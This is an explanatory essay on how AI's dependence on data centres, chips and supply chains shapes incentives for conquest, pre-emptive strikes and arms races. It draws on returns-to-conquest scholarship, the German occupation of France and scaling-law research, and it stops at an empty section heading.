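# How AI's dependence on territory, compute and supply chains affects incentives for war and arms races

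## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on physical things. Companies build and operate their most capable systems in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips, and the biggest of these draw as much electricity as a city. The chips come from a small number of factories, above all in Taiwan. But a finished AI system is a set of computer files, and the methods for making one are ideas that engineers publish, sell and take from job to job. Governments now see AI as a source of wealth and military strength, so people who study war have begun to ask whether it gives states a reason to fight, as they used to ask about oil and coal.

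AI is only partly comparable to older resources such as oil fields and farmland, which an army can seize and use. Taking an AI model doesn't require an army, because anyone who copies the files has the model, and the original owner still has it too. Soldiers could occupy a chip factory and still end up with no chips. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, made this argument in 2022. According to Data Center Dynamics, he said that a TSMC factory needs constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software support, and that it would stop working if someone took it by force. Liu had a company to protect and strong reasons to want Beijing to believe him, but he may still be right.

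*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares compute to oil. It describes AI's processing power as scarce, concentrated in few hands, open to outside control, and useful to both economies and armies. Even if all of that is true, a conqueror may not be able to use the compute it captures. An important resource might be worth invading for, bombing, or only buying more of, and these lead to very different kinds of trouble.

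### Chips, weights and the difference between them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and building permits, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts and provides as much compute as about 1.475 million H100s. The H100 is a chip from the American designer Nvidia that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Epoch AI says sites of this class cost tens of billions of dollars to build.

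The figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November, behind an Amazon site, and said that about one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Even the lower number exceeds the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 megawatts.

Developers use a place like this to train models and to run them. In training, a model processes huge amounts of text, images or other data while software adjusts the numbers inside it, called model weights, until it does its task well. Developers store the weights as files, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model. Running a model, or inference, means giving the trained model a new input and getting an output, as happens each time somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

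Training is often the part of making a model that takes the most compute, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the commission that advises the US Congress on China. This is especially true of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Researchers often measure training compute in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes the point most relevant to war, which is that the capability created by training can be used only by running the model. A state that steals the weights of a very good model but has hardly any chips can therefore barely use it.

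Economists call a good rival if one party's use of it rules out anyone else's, and non-rival if one party's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) built a theory of economic growth on that distinction, which applies fairly easily to AI. Chips are rival, since a chip in Memphis that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time, while the resulting weights are non-rival and can run in Memphis and a thousand other buildings at once. People's skills are also rival because, as Romer points out, somebody who can add cannot be in more than one place at a time. An engineer can also refuse to work for an occupier, or leave.

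Romer distinguishes rivalry from excludability, which is whether an owner can stop others from using a good. A non-rival good can therefore still be excludable. Companies with closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the running model, while developers of open models publish the weights and give up that control. In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer says that rivalry depends on what production makes possible, while excludability depends on the rules a society chooses. Someone who steals a copy of secret weights breaks those rules and gets past the owner's security, but the weights were already non-rival before the theft.

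Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but the chips it needs come from elsewhere. Its owner, SpaceXAI, relies mainly on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. To make the most advanced chips, TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. As USCC notes, only the Dutch firm ASML produces these machines. Their production is therefore a chokepoint, meaning a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that is hard to replace. Someone who wanted to stop the next Colossus could act against TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands rather than at the site itself.

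### Build, buy, copy, seize, destroy

A state that wants AI capability can build, buy, copy or seize it. It can also destroy a rival's capability instead of increasing its own.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of building. The Chinese company equipped it with its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the site at about 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity in November 2026 at 7% of Colossus 2's.

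Most countries have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei, so they buy AI chips from abroad. IAPS describes governments making deals to import them. Customers can also rent computing power. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic among the users of Colossus 2, a data center run by its competitor SpaceXAI. Buyers and renters both depend on the goodwill of the supplier and of the supplier's government, which can impose export controls (legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad).

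Unlike oil, an AI model can be copied. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries without specialised AI chips can download model weights that others paid to train, in versions small enough to run on ordinary servers, and adapt them to local needs. Models can also be copied against their owners' wishes. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to query their models on a large scale and of training competing models on the answers. The USCC calls this an "adversarial distillation attack".

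The usual example of seizing is a hypothetical Chinese invasion of Taiwan that captures TSMC's factories. An army is unlikely to seize a data centre in Memphis, but companies are also building large data centres in more exposed places, including the United Arab Emirates, across the Gulf from Iran.

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* described fires, power cuts and outages in computing, storage and database services. The United States and Israel attacked data centres in Tehran in the same period, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*. Amazon told its customers to back up their data and consider moving their work to other regions,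 which they could do because data is non-rival, although the servers had to stay where they were.

Much of the argument about AI and war depends on the difference between seizure and denial. Seizure means taking an asset in order to use it. Denial means destroying the asset or cutting it off so that a rival cannot use it. Drone attacks, sabotage of a power line and export controls are all forms of denial, although export controls involve no force. The owner's own side can also carry out denial. eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC 'not operable', says chairman* recalls the "broken nest" proposal of some US military academics, which was to wreck TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that Taiwan would no longer be worth having.

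### The timing of an attack, and what might deter it

An attack on Colossus 2 by a hostile government could be preventive or pre-emptive, depending on the government's reason for striking. The attack is preventive if the government expects the site to train, over the next two years, a model that will make the United States much stronger, and would rather fight now than face a stronger America later, even though the United States has no plan to attack. The attack is pre-emptive if the government believes that an American attack is only days away and that models running at the site will help to carry it out.

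Politicians often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably, but the two motives rest on different beliefs and require different evidence. A government with a preventive motive has to forecast what a machine will be able to do, while one with a pre-emptive motive has to judge what an enemy is about to do. In the Colossus 2 example, the preventive attacker worries about training and the pre-emptive attacker about models already in use, though other cases may not fit this division exactly.

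The preventive motive gets most of the attention in writing on AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a newsletter published by the research organisation RAND, describes the fear behind it. If the United States or China thought the other was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it might expect its rival to dominate it economically, technologically and militarily. Great powers with such fears have sometimes started wars.

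Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, so that a state that hits Colossus 2 can expect to lose its own data centres, or something it values more. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Air defences around Memphis, spare capacity elsewhere and copies of the weights in a safe place would all help. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its whole AI ecosystem more resilient. Their purpose is wider than deterrence, but resilience would also deter attacks, since setting a rival back by a week is hardly worth the risk.

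The word "denial" has two meanings here. An attacker who practises denial keeps a rival from using its own AI, while a defender who practises deterrence by denial keeps an attacker from gaining anything by attacking.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether AI makes war more likely is really several questions, and an answer to one of them often passes for an answer to all.

1. Does AI make conquest profitable? Political scientists call the balance the returns to conquest: what a state gains by taking and holding territory or assets by force, minus all the costs of doing so.
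2. Does AI make an attack tempting for some other reason, such as weakening a rival or stopping it from pulling ahead?
3. Does AI speed up military build-ups?

Capturing a rival's compute can reduce the rival's supply without adding to the captor's own. In a hypothetical case, State A has 100 units of compute and State B has 80, half of them at a single site, so A leads by 1.25 to 1. If A captures the site and can run it, A has 140 units to B's 40, a lead of 3.5 to 1. If A captures the site but nothing there works, A still has 100 units to B's 40, a lead of 2.5 to 1. A could have gained that same lead by destroying the site with a missile strike, without occupying it.

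A government that only wants more compute should therefore leave the site alone unless it can operate it. A government that wants a bigger lead gains something in every case, and a strike would probably take the fewest resources, so attack could remain tempting even if conquest would be a waste of effort. These calculations exclude B's response, and retaliation could easily do A more harm than the lead is worth. They also exclude B's models. If B keeps copies of its weights elsewhere, it loses computing capacity but still has its trained models.

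Liu gave two reasons why TSMC would deter China from attacking Taiwan. One was that captured factories would not run, which bears on whether China would gain from conquest. The other, as the Taipei Times (2022) reported, was that China's own economy would suffer badly once TSMC's components stopped arriving. This dependence increases the harm to China from any war that halts the factories, whoever ends up holding them, but only for as long as China can buy from them. Neither reason would do much to restrain a government that could no longer get the chips and wanted its rival to lose them too, so the argument is less general than people tend to assume.

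An attacker may also target a data centre for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as causing economic harm. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, describes an Iranian strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain, which included targeting refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions.

Build-ups need separate treatment from war because they can go on for years without an attack. An arms race is a build-up in which each side arms in response to the other, and it is hard to establish that one side is responding to the other. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the builders are mostly companies with customers to serve, and they would presumably build a great deal even without a foreign rival. Their construction is part of an arms race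 to the extent that governments promote it, or put the results to military use, because another government is doing the same.

A race of that kind can raise or lower the temptation to attack. A rival has a reason to strike one enormous site before it opens, but if the same compute is spread over fifty sites, no single site is worth starting a war over.

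## When conquest pays: theory and cost estimates

A government that is thinking of taking a neighbour's oilfield or data centre can treat the plan as an investment and ask what it would earn. The returns to conquest are then a sum:

net return = (V × e × T) − (F + O × T + X + P)

- V is the asset's value: what it produces in a year under the conqueror, after running costs.
- e is the share of that output the conqueror can extract. It stays below 100%, since the people who do the work have to live on something.
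- T is the number of years the conqueror holds the asset.
- F is the cost of fighting, including the dead and wounded.
- O is the yearly cost of occupation, which pays for garrisons, police and administrators.
- X is the cost of sanctions and of anything else other states do in return.
- P is forgone production: what the soldiers, engineers and factories would have made at home if the government had left them there.

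Suppose a province yields $100 billion a year and the conqueror takes 30% of that for five years, or $150 billion. If the fighting costs $60 billion, the occupation $8 billion a year, sanctions $25 billion and forgone production $15 billion, the conqueror ends up $10 billion ahead. But if the province's output falls by a fifth every year, because skilled people leave and nobody replaces worn-out machines, the same 30% brings in only about $101 billion and the conqueror loses about $39 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who disagree about a single estimate can reach opposite conclusions about whether conquest pays.

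Scholars who argue about whether conquest pays are often considering different parts of this sum. *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), by the political scientist Peter Liberman, is the main modern defence of the view that it can. It asks whether an industrial economy is profitable to hold once conquered, and deliberately leaves out F and X, the cost of the war and the reactions of other states. As his critic Stephen Brooks points out, Liberman readily accepted that conquest usually loses money when these are included. Brooks's *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) addresses the same narrow question.

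Whether conquest pays still matters, because an expansionist government has more reason to attack if captured economies are profitable. Only the danger of the war itself or of other states' reactions then holds it back.

### Wealth that an army can't carry off

The British journalist Norman Angell made the classic case against conquest in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that modern wealth rests on credit, contracts and trade. A conqueror who confiscates this wealth destroys the confidence it depends on, and one who leaves it with its owners gains very little. Liberals in the tradition that Brooks traces to Angell also argue that a state that ruins a trading partner loses a market for its own exports.

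There is a gap in Angell's dilemma, because a conqueror can leave property with its owners and then tax them very heavily.

In *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986), the American political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued that states could now do better by producing and trading than by taking land. His argument is mostly about P in the sum. Even a conquest that brings in more than the war cost is a bad investment if the same people and money would have earned more at home.

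Rosecrance later added that people, unlike land, can leave and take their knowledge with them. He gave the example of Kuwait, where Saddam Hussein's men searched the banks' computers after Iraq invaded in August 1990 and found that the cash had already been transferred abroad electronically. Brooks thinks the argument is weaker for people than for cash. Most residents of a conquered country could not get out, and an invader who quickly shut the borders could trap even those with the means to travel. But the most highly skilled people are also the most mobile, so the losses might be large relative to the number of refugees.

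Many scholars took a simpler view, which Liberman calls the quagmire perspective. On this view, modern people are nationalists, so they will strike, sabotage and work slowly until the occupier spends more on repression than it extracts. Nationalism therefore lowers e and raises O. Liberman set out to show that scholars had assumed this without testing it.

### What Germany took from France

Liberman studied five occupations of industrial societies: the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945, the Nazi occupation of Western Europe, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe from 1945 to 1989. Liberman concluded that ruthless invaders can profit from such societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. A richer society has more to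 take, and its people depend on wages and on food that others grow, so an occupier has more to threaten them with. Conquest did not yield much in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, which Liberman attributed to occupiers who were not ruthless enough.

Nazi-occupied France is the most striking case. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares France's payments to Germany with the size of the French economy.

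| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The percentages are probably somewhat too high because the official GDP figures miss a large black market. But the percentages also leave out what German forces seized, most of it in 1940. Adjusted for inflation, the payments came to 111% of France's 1939 GDP. The historian Alan Milward, whom Occhino and colleagues cite, estimated that over the whole war Germany drew revenue from the occupied countries equal to 40% of its domestic tax revenue. France supplied 42% of the revenue from occupied countries, equal to about 17% of Germany's domestic tax revenue.

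Germany did this with little direct force. In 1940 it charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. According to the French negotiators, the head of the German economic delegation said "with that money the Germans will be able to buy the whole of France." Germany also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by about half. The French central bank credited the money to a German account, and German buyers spent it on French goods.

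The collaborationist government in Vichy had to provide the funds, and it raised 30% through taxes, 36% through borrowing and 34% by creating new money. So Germany avoided Angell's dilemma by leaving French property mostly in French hands and having the French state collect the money. That kept O low, and e was more than a third in each full year of the occupation. Germany also bought French goods on credit through a trade-clearing agreement, and by the end of 1943 it owed France another 118.8 billion francs.

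Occhino and colleagues estimate that paying for the German occupation meant cutting French consumption by 16% for twenty years, and that forced labour in Germany and wage controls added to the damage. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), the published version of the research, describes these estimates as lower bounds. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes their judgement that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact."

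The occupation of France is strong evidence that a conqueror can extract wealth from a modern population, but much weaker evidence that conquest is a good investment. The French economy shrank quickly while Germany was drawing on it, so Germany could hardly have sustained the 1943 yield for decades. Germany also held the country for only four years and then lost the war. Liberman blamed the decline on shortages of raw materials more than on resistance. If he was right, his strongest example has the weakness that later writers thought decisive, because French factories under German control couldn't get everything they needed.

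Brooks has two further objections. The first is that Liberman could study only countries that an invader had beaten and controlled well enough to exploit. A population that fights hard against invasion would probably also resist occupation, but such countries tend to be missing from the sample because invaders fail to conquer them or don't try. Nazi Germany could exploit France fairly easily, but we don't know what it would have got out of Britain.

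His other objection is that the Soviet empire, Liberman's only case from after 1945, fits the theory badly. The Soviet Union extracted a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but later it subsidized its allies. A RAND study estimated that the empire cost up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. In 1988, a report estimating the subsidy to these allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov.

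Liberman anticipated this objection, arguing that the subsidies were smaller than what the East European governments spent on their armies, which served Soviet defence. His argument depends on whether those armies would have fought for Moscow. Brooks has good reason to doubt that they would have, because Soviet troops had crushed uprisings or reforms in two of the countries.

The French and East German cases suggest that e and V depend on T. An occupier can take stocks, machinery and money in the first few years, and may profit greatly. Holding an advanced economy for decades means keeping it productive, which is harder. Multiplying the first year's takings by the length of the occupation will therefore give an estimate that is far too high.

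### A factory that makes one part

Brooks argues that even if the population did not resist at all, conquering an advanced economy would yield less than it used to, because firms now spread production across countries. In his example, an invader captures a country with a car industry. In the past, the invader would have gained nearly everything needed to build the car. Now the engine may come from one country, the body panels from a second and the suspension from a third, so the invader gains only a transmission factory.

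The factory still has some value to its new owner, who can build plants for the missing parts, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad, all at a cost that earlier conquerors didn't face. The owner can also sell transmissions to the carmaker. Brooks expects the carmaker to buy for a while and then find another supplier, since the factory might be bombed, the roads and ports might close, and sanctions often follow an invasion. The carmaker also stops investing in the factory, which soon becomes outdated. V in the sum therefore falls every year as the factory loses its buyer and its technology ages.

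Much of this depends on the carmaker having other suppliers. Brooks says that a conqueror who captures an important stage of production with few substitutes may be able to demand a high price. That qualification matters more now than it did in 1999. A chokepoint in the chip industry may be nearly impossible to run without foreign help, as TSMC's former chairman argued, but if a conqueror did manage to run it, customers would have no other supplier.

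Research has spread across borders too. Brooks cites a study of information technology and biotechnology in which the number of new alliances between firms rose from an average of 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271.3 in the mid-1980s. Many of the partners are competitors, such as IBM, Siemens and Toshiba, which agreed in 1992 to develop a memory chip together. An invader that takes over one partner gets only part of a technology, and the other partners have good reasons to stop sharing. If the invader's own firms belong to such alliances, it may bomb a laboratory that those firms need.

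The most interesting part of Brooks's argument concerns economies that live from knowledge. He makes three points that would hold even if the workers were docile:

- Machines are worth less without the people who know them. The Soviet Union could move some German scientists east after 1945, but no conqueror can move a whole skilled workforce and expect it to work as before.
- Investors will stay away. New products need risk capital, and an invader can't convincingly promise to leave profits alone, because no court or electorate in the conquered country can hold it to the promise. It would have to use its own capital, or borrow at high rates.
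- Supervision gets in the way of invention. An occupier has to watch for shirking and for work that helps the resistance. A foreman can see whether a farm labourer is digging. It is much harder to tell whether an engineer who is staring out of the window is solving a problem or avoiding it, so the occupier watches more closely, and people who are closely watched tend to invent less.

These arguments are persuasive, but they are deductions. Brooks admits that there are too few cases for a strong test, because nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. Eastern Europe does not count because it lagged well behind the West. Perhaps nobody has tried because the returns are low, as Brooks believes, but nuclear weapons and alliances could also explain it.

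Brooks adds that firms from rich countries can often buy what an army would otherwise have to seize. American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations by 1989, so the United States had little to gain by invading. Buying works only if the owners are willing to sell and their government lets them. Export controls on AI chips remove this option for the states they target, but that doesn't mean conquest would be profitable for those states.

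### Why rich states leave oil alone

None of this explains why strong countries leave weak, oil-rich neighbours alone. An occupier can pump oil with its own engineers, without local inventors, and sell it anywhere. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) look for the answer to this puzzle in the conqueror's economy instead of the victim's.

They describe two opposing effects of productivity (how much a country produces from the people and equipment it has) on the cost of conquest. A more productive state gives up more output for each worker or machine it diverts to war, but it also needs fewer of them to win because it has better weapons and logistics.

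Suppose an invasion requires 100,000 soldiers for a year, each of whom would have produced $50,000 in a civilian job. The forgone production is $5 billion. Now suppose civilian productivity doubles, so that each soldier would have produced $100,000. If better weapons cut the number of soldiers needed to 80,000, the cost rises to $8 billion. If they cut it to 40,000, the cost falls to $4 billion. The required force would have to halve, to 50,000, to offset the doubling of civilian productivity.

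Which effect is larger therefore depends on where a society directs its innovation efforts. Coe and Markowitz document that investment in innovation has gone mainly to civilian purposes since at least 1950. They expect civilian gains to exceed military ones, and conquest to become less profitable as countries get richer.

To test this, Coe and Markowitz chose about the most tempting prize available, the oil and gas reserves of the Persian Gulf, and two possible conquerors with very different levels of productivity, the United States and Iraq. Nobody has fought exactly these wars, so they used the costs of comparable ones to set upper and lower bounds on the profit. They cite several estimates of what the Iraq war cost the United States. They find both effects, but higher productivity lowers the profit overall, by enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity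 states.

The choice of target makes the result more convincing, because if the richest easily extractable reserves in the world don't repay a rich conqueror, few other targets will. The theory also explains why a poorer state might be more tempted, since its soldiers have less valuable work to do at home. Iraq, for example, invaded Kuwait, but an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months, so T was very short and X enormous.

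The bounds still depend on a comparison with wars that involved large numbers of well-paid troops, long supply lines and years of counterinsurgency. Cheaper ways of fighting or policing would change the estimates. The finding also concerns only profit, and a government may accept a loss to keep oil from an enemy or because it fears that someone will cut off its supply.

### The land that states still take

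Governments' behaviour fits the economic argument in some ways. Jonathan Markowitz, Christopher Fariss and Blake McMahon argue in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (2019) that how a state makes its money shapes what it wants from its armed forces. A state that depends on land rents, such as income from oil or farmland, gains directly by controlling more land, while one that depends on making goods mainly needs customers and suppliers. They find that states more dependent on land rents invest more in the ability to send forces far from home. The finding comes from comparing countries, so other differences between them may explain part of it.

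Emily Meierding argues in *Dismantling the Oil Wars Myth* (2016) that states rarely go to war even to seize oil. Invasion can damage the wells, occupation is expensive, other states object, and foreign companies hesitate to invest in a newly seized field. These obstacles correspond closely to the terms in the sum. They also apply fairly well to AI infrastructure, which is at least as easy to damage as an oilfield and depends more on foreign maintenance.

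But conquest still happens. Dan Altman, in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020), found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, while attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than scholars had thought. Before 1945, a state would often start a war and then occupy large areas. More recently, states have tended to seize a small area quickly, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hope that the owner won't think it worth a war.

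These states have found cases where F and O in the sum are close to zero, and V is often small as well. Altman's findings are therefore compatible with those of Coe and Markowitz, because a rich state can find the conquest of the Gulf unprofitable and still take an empty island. Its motive for taking the island may have little to do with profit, since governments also want territory for bases, votes or national pride.

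### What military AI would change

Coe and Markowitz's conclusion depends on civilian innovation staying ahead of military innovation. Judged by its funding, AI seems to meet that condition comfortably, because companies build most of the large data centres. If AI makes civilian workers and machines more productive, a government also gives up more by sending them to war.

The calculation depends on how much each sector gains from AI, however, and research spending is a poor guide to that because armed forces can adopt technology that civilians paid for. Software that recognises objects for a warehouse robot can also help a drone find a tank, and a model that plans deliveries can plan an army's supplies. A mostly civilian research budget could therefore still produce larger gains for the military. In the earlier example, if AI doubles civilian productivity, it makes conquest cheaper only if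 it cuts the required forces by more than half.

Fighting with machines instead of soldiers still means forgoing other production. An army of autonomous drones uses chips, batteries and factory time that could otherwise go to civilian buyers. If compute is scarce, using it to fight a war could be very expensive.

Modest changes in several terms of the calculation can matter more than a dramatic change in one. In the earlier example of a province whose output falls by a fifth every year, the conqueror lost $39 billion. If AI halves the cost of the fighting, from $60 billion to $30 billion, the conqueror still loses about $9 billion. If AI also halves the cost of occupation over the five years, from $40 billion to $20 billion, the conqueror makes about $11 billion. But if AI has meanwhile doubled forgone production to $30 billion, the conqueror loses about $4 billion.

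The example also assumes that only the attacker improves. A defender with cheap drones and good targeting software can sink ships and destroy supply trucks, which raises F. Whether AI favours attack or defence is an open question, and the answer probably varies with terrain, distance and which side has more AI.

AI may help a conqueror most during occupation. Long before current AI, Liberman argued that new technology would strengthen police more than rebels. Brooks quotes him as saying that video cameras, miniature microphones and computerised data banks had "more Orwellian than libertarian applications." At the time, people still had to watch the recordings and read the files. AI can do much of that work, so an occupier could monitor a whole population with far fewer informers and clerks. The occupier might also need fewer willing soldiers. Soldiers sometimes refuse cruel orders, which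 limits the ruthlessness that Liberman thought profitable, and replacing them with machines would remove that limit.

Surveillance solves only part of Brooks's problem. Software can detect when an engineer misses work or writes to the resistance, but it would be less effective against one who comes in every day and contributes no good ideas. Surveillance also will not persuade foreign banks to invest. AI-assisted occupation would therefore raise the yield of mines, farms and power stations more than that of research firms.

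That could change if AI systems took over much of the research. Brooks's argument depends on wealth lying in people's knowledge, but an economy run largely by AI would hold more of its wealth in machines, which can't flee or withhold effort as workers can. A conqueror could install its own models on captured hardware and do without the local engineers. It would still need replacement chips and parts, so Brooks's point about the transmission factory would hold even if his point about knowledge workers didn't.

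Occupation and extraction hardly matter for the small, quick seizures that Altman describes. The deterrent is the risk of a fight, and a state that can send unmanned boats or aircraft risks fewer of its own people. Cheap military AI could therefore make these seizures more common, particularly of remote mines or stretches of sea. A large data centre is a less likely target because its owner would have good reason to fight for it.

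## How far AI capability depends on compute, energy and land

The value of a captured data centre depends on how closely an AI model's capability follows the compute that goes into it. If capability rises with the number of chips, a large site is valuable to capture, at least until someone opens a larger one. Few sites would be worth fighting over if a laboratory could match the leaders with a hundredth of their chips.

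### From arithmetic to ability

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how badly it predicts. Around 2020 researchers found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow, and they named such curves scaling laws. The best-known version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of weights in the model.
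- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the error that would remain in even the best model, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

Training a model takes roughly C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per weight per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software calculates how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

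Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI traced such curves over six orders of magnitude in 2020, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They advised developers to put most of any new compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice in 2022, finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should train a model twice as large on twice as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error partly to the small models used in the earlier experiments.

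Adding compute reduces an AI model's error quickly at first and then more slowly. Studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite find that avoidable error falls as a power of compute, with an exponent between about 0.09 and 0.15. At those values, ten times the compute removes only 19 to 30% of the avoidable error, and removing the same share of what remains takes another tenfold increase.

Text prediction is now only the first stage of training, which developers call pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came from this later training alone.

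Researchers haven't agreed on a formula for how performance improves with compute in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found a power law, with larger models learning more from the same compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, fitted an S-shaped curve instead. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute continues to bring a small improvement, while an S-curve has a ceiling that only a better method or a larger model can raise.

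Models can also use more compute while they answer. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and their scores on maths tests tend to rise by the same amount each time the chain doubles in length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, but at a much higher cost per answer. Using these models widely therefore takes even more chips.

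### Diminishing returns, and how far they go

AI benchmark scores have kept rising since late 2024, when headlines announced that scaling was dead. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also disappointed many people the following February, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

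Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind that index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added the same amount. Based on their central estimate, that amount is about 0.39 units, a bit more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

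The leading models in that study gained about 0.55 units a year. Better methods would have supplied roughly 0.3 of that even with no growth in compute, so growth in compute accounts for about half the progress, with a wide margin of error. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods would be about eight months behind. That is a serious handicap in a race, but a much smaller one than the tenfold difference in compute suggests.

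Both the index and the study rest on benchmarks, and developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. The eight-month figure may therefore be too high or too low. There is more support for the general pattern that each extra chip adds less capability than the last, since it appears in both pre-training losses and the benchmark scale. Nobody has yet found the point where more chips add nothing.

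### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run on its list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis could repeat that run in about ten days if its chips averaged 40% of their top speed.

Fivefold growth may not last, because the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Developers have outpaced it partly by training for longer, but Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months not to be worthwhile, and frontier training runs may reach that limit around 2027. The leading laboratories have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once their share is large enough, growth in their computing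 power will depend on total chip production.

AI data centres keep growing. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion data centre by January 2028, about two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide will draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, the American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity today.

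Most of this equipment is in the United States, which had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, compared with about 15% in China and about 5% in the European Union, according to IAPS. Ownership of the machines is even more concentrated than their location. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

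A shortage of chips, rather than of land or energy, mostly explains China's small share of AI compute. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. According to an estimate used by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, however, it made only 1 to 4% as many AI chips as American firms in 2025. They judge that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly produce. Chinese AI would therefore gain a great deal from more chips and almost nothing from more land. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

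### Doing more with fewer chips

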